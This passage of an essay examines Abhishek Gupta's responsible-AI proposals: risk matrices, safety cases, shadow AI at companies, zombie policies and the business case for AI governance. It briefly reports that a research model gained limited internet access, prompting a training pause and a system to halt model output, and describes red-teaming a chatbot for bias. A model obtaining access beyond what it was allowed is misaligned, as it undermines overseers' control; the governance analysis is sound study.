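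The 2026 article shows that companies can carry out several of these ideas. A health care analytics company built an ethics checklist into its DevOps pipeline, and no model goes into use until its checklist is complete. This is very close to what Gupta and Galinkin proposed. A Nordic energy company added "impact awareness" to its performance reviews, and a logistics firm added questions about data use and consent to its regular project retrospectives.

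These cases show that the practices are feasible, but they include no comparison of how often the companies' models harmed people before and after adopting them. Ruster quotes a 2021 assessment by Jessica Morley and colleagues that there was still "little evidence" that such tools make algorithms easier to govern. The MIT Sloan interviews are newer but don't provide that evidence either. A compliance officer at one company described a checklist that engineers and compliance staff review without independent verification.

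### Risks with no record

Gupta wanted to fill the matrix with data from past cases, an approach that works best for harms that happen often. Suppose the exchange contains 30 years' worth of records from models like the bank's, and no attacker has stolen data from one. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of such a clean record is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Even if the risk is 10% a year, the record would be clean about 4% of the time. So a clean record does little to show whether a rare disaster is unlikely or almost impossible, and a new kind of system may have no relevant records at all.

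Pre-mortems are the part of the method best suited to such risks because people can imagine a failure that has never happened, though they still have to take it seriously. Some participants in the 2020 workshop worried that the commission hadn't addressed superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute advised the government to dispel "unwarranted misrepresentations" of the subject, given "how distant and perhaps unlikely it is".

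By 2026 at least one leading developer was planning for dangers that have no track record. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

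A safety case differs from Gupta's matrix mainly in how it handles missing evidence. If the matrix is filled in from past incidents, a harm that has never occurred gets a low likelihood and the project continues. A safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons for thinking the system is safe enough, so a lack of evidence is a reason to wait. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly ties safeguards to what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it yet. That approach would be excessive for most of the bank's problems, because past cases are plentiful and mistakes are usually reversible.

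OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Gupta's report had similarly asked agencies, in general terms, for a clear way to deactivate a system when things go wrong.

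A weakness of safety cases is that developers write them about their own products. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models.

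## Company policy and the adoption of generative AI

Gupta wrote the 2021 report for people who build AI systems. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employees could bring AI into their work without building anything. Gupta told RBC Borealis (formerly Borealis AI) that an AI system used to require technical staff, data and computing power, but now "all you need is a browser and a creative prompt". He gave the examples of a human resources employee using a chatbot to rank job applications and an accountant using one to write a finance report.

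Controls placed only in development do not cover this kind of use. The bank tests its loan model for fairness before launch, but a loan officer might paste an application into a chatbot and ask whether the applicant looks reliable. The chatbot could be just as biased as the model, but nobody tests it because there is no project, no lead data scientist and no launch date. Pasting the application also sends the applicant's financial details outside the bank.

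Gupta thought top-down governance no longer worked because managers couldn't see what was happening across the company. One BCG client's head of enterprise risk similarly told consultants that he was comfortable with the controls on official AI projects but worried about "all the AI he doesn't know about".

### Early investment and red teaming

Gupta and his BCG colleagues gave their first advice on the new tools in the BCG Henderson Institute's *What ChatGPT Reveals About the Urgent Need for Responsible AI*. They were most concerned about "capability overhang", meaning abilities and dangers that even a system's developers don't know about until users find them. For example, users got ChatGPT to simulate a computer and made music with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by turning sound into pictures. A company that adopts a chatbot to write marketing copy therefore can't list every use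 in advance, and the controls it designs for that copy won't work for software.

Their main advice was to invest early in responsible AI. BCG had found that a responsible AI program takes three years on average to mature, so a company that waits for a serious failure before investing will have weak controls for years afterward.

An average like this can be too optimistic if it covers only companies that finished. Suppose ten companies start programs. Three mature after 2, 3 and 4 years, and the other seven are still unfinished after five. The average for the first three is 3 years, but the other seven have already taken longer. Only 16% of companies in BCG's 2022 survey had fully mature programs, according to Mills, Singer and colleagues in *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, which Gupta co-wrote.

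For the short term, Gupta and his colleagues recommended red teaming and clear guidance on copyright, since models learn from copyrighted material. Red teaming, a practice from cybersecurity, means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Their example was a university career-advice chatbot, which a red team might find suggests fewer science and engineering careers to women. The team could send it 200 pairs of questions, identical except for the student's gender, and compare the answers. This works well for a failure that someone has thought of, but it doesn't address tools the company doesn't know it is using.

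In the longer term, they hoped suppliers would state what their systems do well, such as moderating English-language posts about technology, and insure themselves against claims if the systems failed at those tasks. Cover for unknown capabilities would cost more. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are none for a capability nobody has discovered yet. Gupta's risk matrix has the same problem with new dangers.

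### Tools from outside suppliers

Many companies don't build any of the AI they use. In early 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG surveyed 1,240 people at organizations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. BCG reported that 53% of the organizations relied solely on third-party AI tools and that 55% of AI failures came from such tools. Failure here means an ethical or technical lapse that could get a company into trouble, for example with a regulator.

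Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2023) argue in *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, the survey's full report, that a responsible AI program that focuses on in-house systems leaves out a large part of the risk. The 55% figure supports this, but it doesn't show that bought tools are riskier than tools a company builds itself. Suppose companies use 1,000 AI tools, 700 of them bought, and 100 fail. If 55 of the failures are in bought tools, about 8% of the bought tools fail (55 of 700), compared with 15% of the in-house ones (45 of 300).

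A fifth of the organizations that used third-party tools didn't evaluate the tools' risks. Those that used seven evaluation methods, such as audits and contract terms, were more than twice as likely to find lapses as those that used three (51% against 24%). A company that knows of few failures may therefore just not be checking for them.

### Shadow AI and secret cyborgs

A company can audit a tool only if it knows that its staff use it. In *Beware the Emergence of Shadow AI* (2023), Gupta described how staff come to use tools without the company's knowledge. A marketing team that wanted new software used to have to ask its manager for a budget and the IT department for help, and the people in charge of risk and compliance learned about the software through those requests. Generative AI removed these controls. Someone on the team can now sign up online for Midjourney, an image generator,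 for a few dollars.

Gupta worried most about confidential information. An employee who types a client's data into ChatGPT may break the company's promises to that client, and if the provider trains a later model on the data, other users might be able to extract it. Renieris and colleagues recount that something similar had already happened at Samsung, where three employees entered source code and internal meeting notes into ChatGPT.

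By 2024, Microsoft had announced its Copilot+ PCs, which run AI on the device. In *Secret Cyborgs and Their AI Shadows*, Gupta (2024) expected them to produce more "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI without their employer's knowledge or endorsement. Blocking a chatbot's website doesn't stop employees from using a model that runs on their laptops. Gupta also thought secret users would outperform their colleagues, which would be unfair to people who followed the rules.

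His 2023 remedies make permission easier to get:

- **A short policy** says where staff may use generative AI and where it is strictly off limits.
- **A committee** decides quickly on requests for new tools, looking hardest at the riskiest, and learns from the requests what staff need.
- **A controlled gateway** carries requests to outside AI systems, so that the company can check what goes in and out.
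- **Responsible AI champions** give colleagues practical help.

In *Unmasking Secret Cyborgs and Illuminating Their AI Shadows* (2024), Gupta added that staff should regularly report their AI use, that the company should keep a registry of its AI systems, and that auditors should check both. He also wanted named people to be accountable for AI governance, although he had told RBC Borealis that it should become a shared responsibility.

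The fast committee is probably the best of these ideas, because people have less reason to go around a process that gives them an answer quickly. Mandatory reporting looks weaker. Honest employees will fill in the form, but secret cyborgs, who by definition hide their AI use from their employer, have no reason to report it if they could be fired for it. To get them to report, a company would have to promise not to punish past use.

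Gupta's views on monitoring are also in tension. He called Recall, a Copilot+ feature that keeps a history of everything the user does, a "panopticon feature". But he wanted employers to use AI to monitor how their staff use AI, and he didn't discuss how much of this monitoring employees should have to accept.

### Whether bans or approved tools work

Gupta wrote that in many cases banning generative AI "will only make the shadows darker", because the productivity gains are too attractive for people to give up. His short policy does prohibit some uses. In 2023, BCG similarly argued that companies were wrong either to block the tools or to let their use grow under loose oversight.

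Later surveys support his view that unapproved use is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that break their employer's policies and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. Udinmwen's *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly use banned AI tools. The figures aren't directly comparable, because someone can break a policy while using an approved tool. Some of this research also comes from companies with something to sell. KPMG, a consultancy, features the 44% figure in *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), which promotes a strategy for managing the problem.

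It is less clear what reduces unapproved use. In the 2025 study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both. An approved tool therefore doesn't always replace the public one. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month even though companies are supplying more AI. But unapproved use might be even higher without the approved tools.

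*Shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, a survey by Section, which sells AI training, has the most direct comparison for bans. At companies that ban AI, 43% of knowledge workers use it regularly, compared with 64% at companies with no stated policy. If the ban caused the whole difference, it would stop 210 of every 1,000 workers from using AI regularly and leave 430 using it in secret. Supporters and opponents of bans can both cite this result. But the difference may have other causes, since companies that ban AI may be in more cautious industries, and workers under a ban have more reason to lie in a survey.

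The number of users matters less than what they do with the tools. One person pasting client files into a free chatbot is worse than 50 people using it to fix their grammar. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, IBM found in 2025 that breaches cost organizations with high levels of shadow AI $670,000 more on average, although those organizations may have had weaker security in general. A company could get better evidence by giving an approved tool to half its offices first and comparing how much confidential data leaves each half through other tools.

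### Zombie policies

A rule about AI can also stay in force after it stops making sense. In *Three Strategies for Responsible AI Practitioners to Avoid Zombie Policies* (2024), Gupta gave a three-part test for such "zombie policies". A policy is *outdated* if it no longer suits current conditions or knowledge, *ineffective* if it doesn't achieve its goals, and *discredited* if research or practice has shown it to be flawed or harmful.

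Gupta thought these policies survive because changing them takes effort and political will, some people benefit from them, and whoever introduced them fears losing face. Managers also risk more blame for lifting a ban on chatbots than for keeping it. If data leaks a month after a manager lifts the ban, everyone knows whose decision it was, but if staff leak data by secretly using chatbots under the ban, the manager can say that they broke the rules.

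Suppose the bank banned "AI chatbots" in May 2023, after the Samsung leak, and reviews the ban in late 2026. By then its word processor drafts letters, and its email program includes an AI agent that can open customer files and send messages on its own. In an anonymous survey, 40% of staff say they use chatbots at work, but the bank has no record of a leak.

| Part of the test | What the review finds | Result |
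|---|---|---|
| Outdated | The ban covers websites where staff type in questions. Nobody knows whether it covers the drafting feature or the agent. | Yes |
| Ineffective | Many staff ignore it. The clean record proves little, because anyone who reported a leak would have to admit breaking the ban. | Probably |
| Discredited | The worry about leaks is still sound, but the assumption that staff would obey is not. | In part |

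Gupta defined a zombie policy as one that is outdated, ineffective *or* discredited, so the ban qualifies. But simply abolishing it would be a mistake, because an agent could send the wrong letter to a thousand customers before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot can leak only what someone gives it. The bank might allow the drafting feature, keep customer files out of public chatbots, and let the agent prepare messages that only a person can send. The bank would also have to find out which of its programs contain AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists AI features built into business software among the things that make AI use harder for organizations to see.

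Gupta proposed three remedies. The first is to review policies every three or six months, using staff surveys, incident rates and the questions people ask at company meetings. The second is to pilot a new policy before applying it everywhere. The bank could give the new rules to 50 loan officers for three months and compare them with 50 still under the ban. The third is a culture in which people can change their minds. Gupta noticed that employees without a technical background often stay quiet about a bad policy because they assume they have misunderstood it.

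Frequent reviews have a drawback too, since staff may stop keeping track of rules that change every quarter. Reviews also don't remove the fear of losing face, especially if the person who wrote the policy runs them. Putting an expiry date on the ban would help, because someone would then have to argue for keeping it.

### Values as product features

In "Bring Human Values to AI", published in Harvard Business Review in spring 2024, Gupta and four co-authors also argued that companies that sell AI products must design values into them. The same five made this case for a wider audience in *Your AI products' values and behaviors could make or break your business* (Candelon, Abernethy and colleagues, 2024). They think customers will increasingly choose AI products by how the products behave, so safety or fairness becomes a feature, like speed.

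A company first decides whose values its AI should follow, and it can adopt existing values or write its own. BMW based its AI values on EU requirements for trustworthy AI. DeepMind used an idea from the philosopher John Rawls and asked people to propose rules without knowing how the rules would affect them personally. The results focused on helping the most disadvantaged. The company then builds the values into the product as limits on what it may do, trains it with human feedback, and monitors it for unexpected behavior after release, as drug companies do for side effects. A company that builds on someone else's model has less control, because it can make only limited adjustments to the model and doesn't know what data it was trained on. Candelon and colleagues therefore suggest examining the values of outside models before signing a contract.

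They cite OpenAI's marketing of GPT-4 as 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to improper requests. This is a good example of a company turning a value into a number. It also shows how little one number measures, since a model that refused every request would score 100%.

Values also conflict. A product for elderly people should keep them safe, but it can undermine their dignity by helping too much. One of the column's solutions is to serve customers who share a priority, as the search engine DuckDuckGo does for people who care most about privacy. This works when the person who chooses the product also lives with the consequences. The women the bank's model rejects didn't choose it. The software supplier's customer is the bank, so the market gives these women little protection. Candelon and colleagues' other suggestion, an AI watchdog with real independence and authority inside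 the company, would protect them better.

### The business case

In *Hallucinating and moving fast*, a post on his own site, Gupta proposed replacing the old Facebook motto "move fast and break things" with "move fast and fix things". The new motto doesn't quite fit his argument, because he thought corrections come too slowly to keep up with innovation. He argued that companies should instead anticipate where problems will appear, which would let them move faster, just as good brakes let a Formula 1 driver go faster.

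Comparing responsible AI to a car's brakes explains why a company might want it, but a driver who brakes too late gets hurt, while a company's mistakes often hurt other people. Better safeguards may also just lead a company to release more products, with the same total harm.

The evidence that responsible AI benefits companies comes mostly from BCG's surveys. In the 2022 survey, half of the companies with mature programs said responsible AI had given them better products and services, compared with 19% of the others. Mills and colleagues also reported that companies that put their responsible AI program ahead of expanding their AI had nearly 30% fewer failures. *Emerging AI Governance is an Opportunity for Business Leaders* (Gupta, Uuk and colleagues, 2023) cites a BCG study for a 9% reduction in failures. Both figures may describe the same result, because a fall in the failure rate from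 32% to 23%, for example, is 9 percentage points but 28% in relative terms. If so, the 2023 article should have said percentage points.

These findings are all correlations. A profitable company can afford both better products and a responsible AI program, and executives who believe in their program are likely to credit it with good results. In the 2023 survey, companies whose chief executive took a hands-on role reported 58% more business benefits, but chief executives may also prefer to join programs that are already going well. The failure figures are also hard to interpret, because companies that check for failures more often find more of them.

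The share of companies BCG counts as leaders in responsible AI rose from 16% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, but BCG notes that it surveyed different people each year. BCG also sells help with responsible AI, so it had an interest in the results. Its surveys can't separate the effect of a responsible AI program from the effect of being a well-run company.

Whether responsible AI is profitable probably depends on the task. The bank's unfair model rejected women who would have repaid and approved others who defaulted, so a more accurate model would be both fairer and more profitable. However, correcting rejection letters that give the wrong reason costs money, and most applicants never find out about the error. A bank that adopted responsible AI only to make money would therefore fix the model but not the letters until a regulator noticed.
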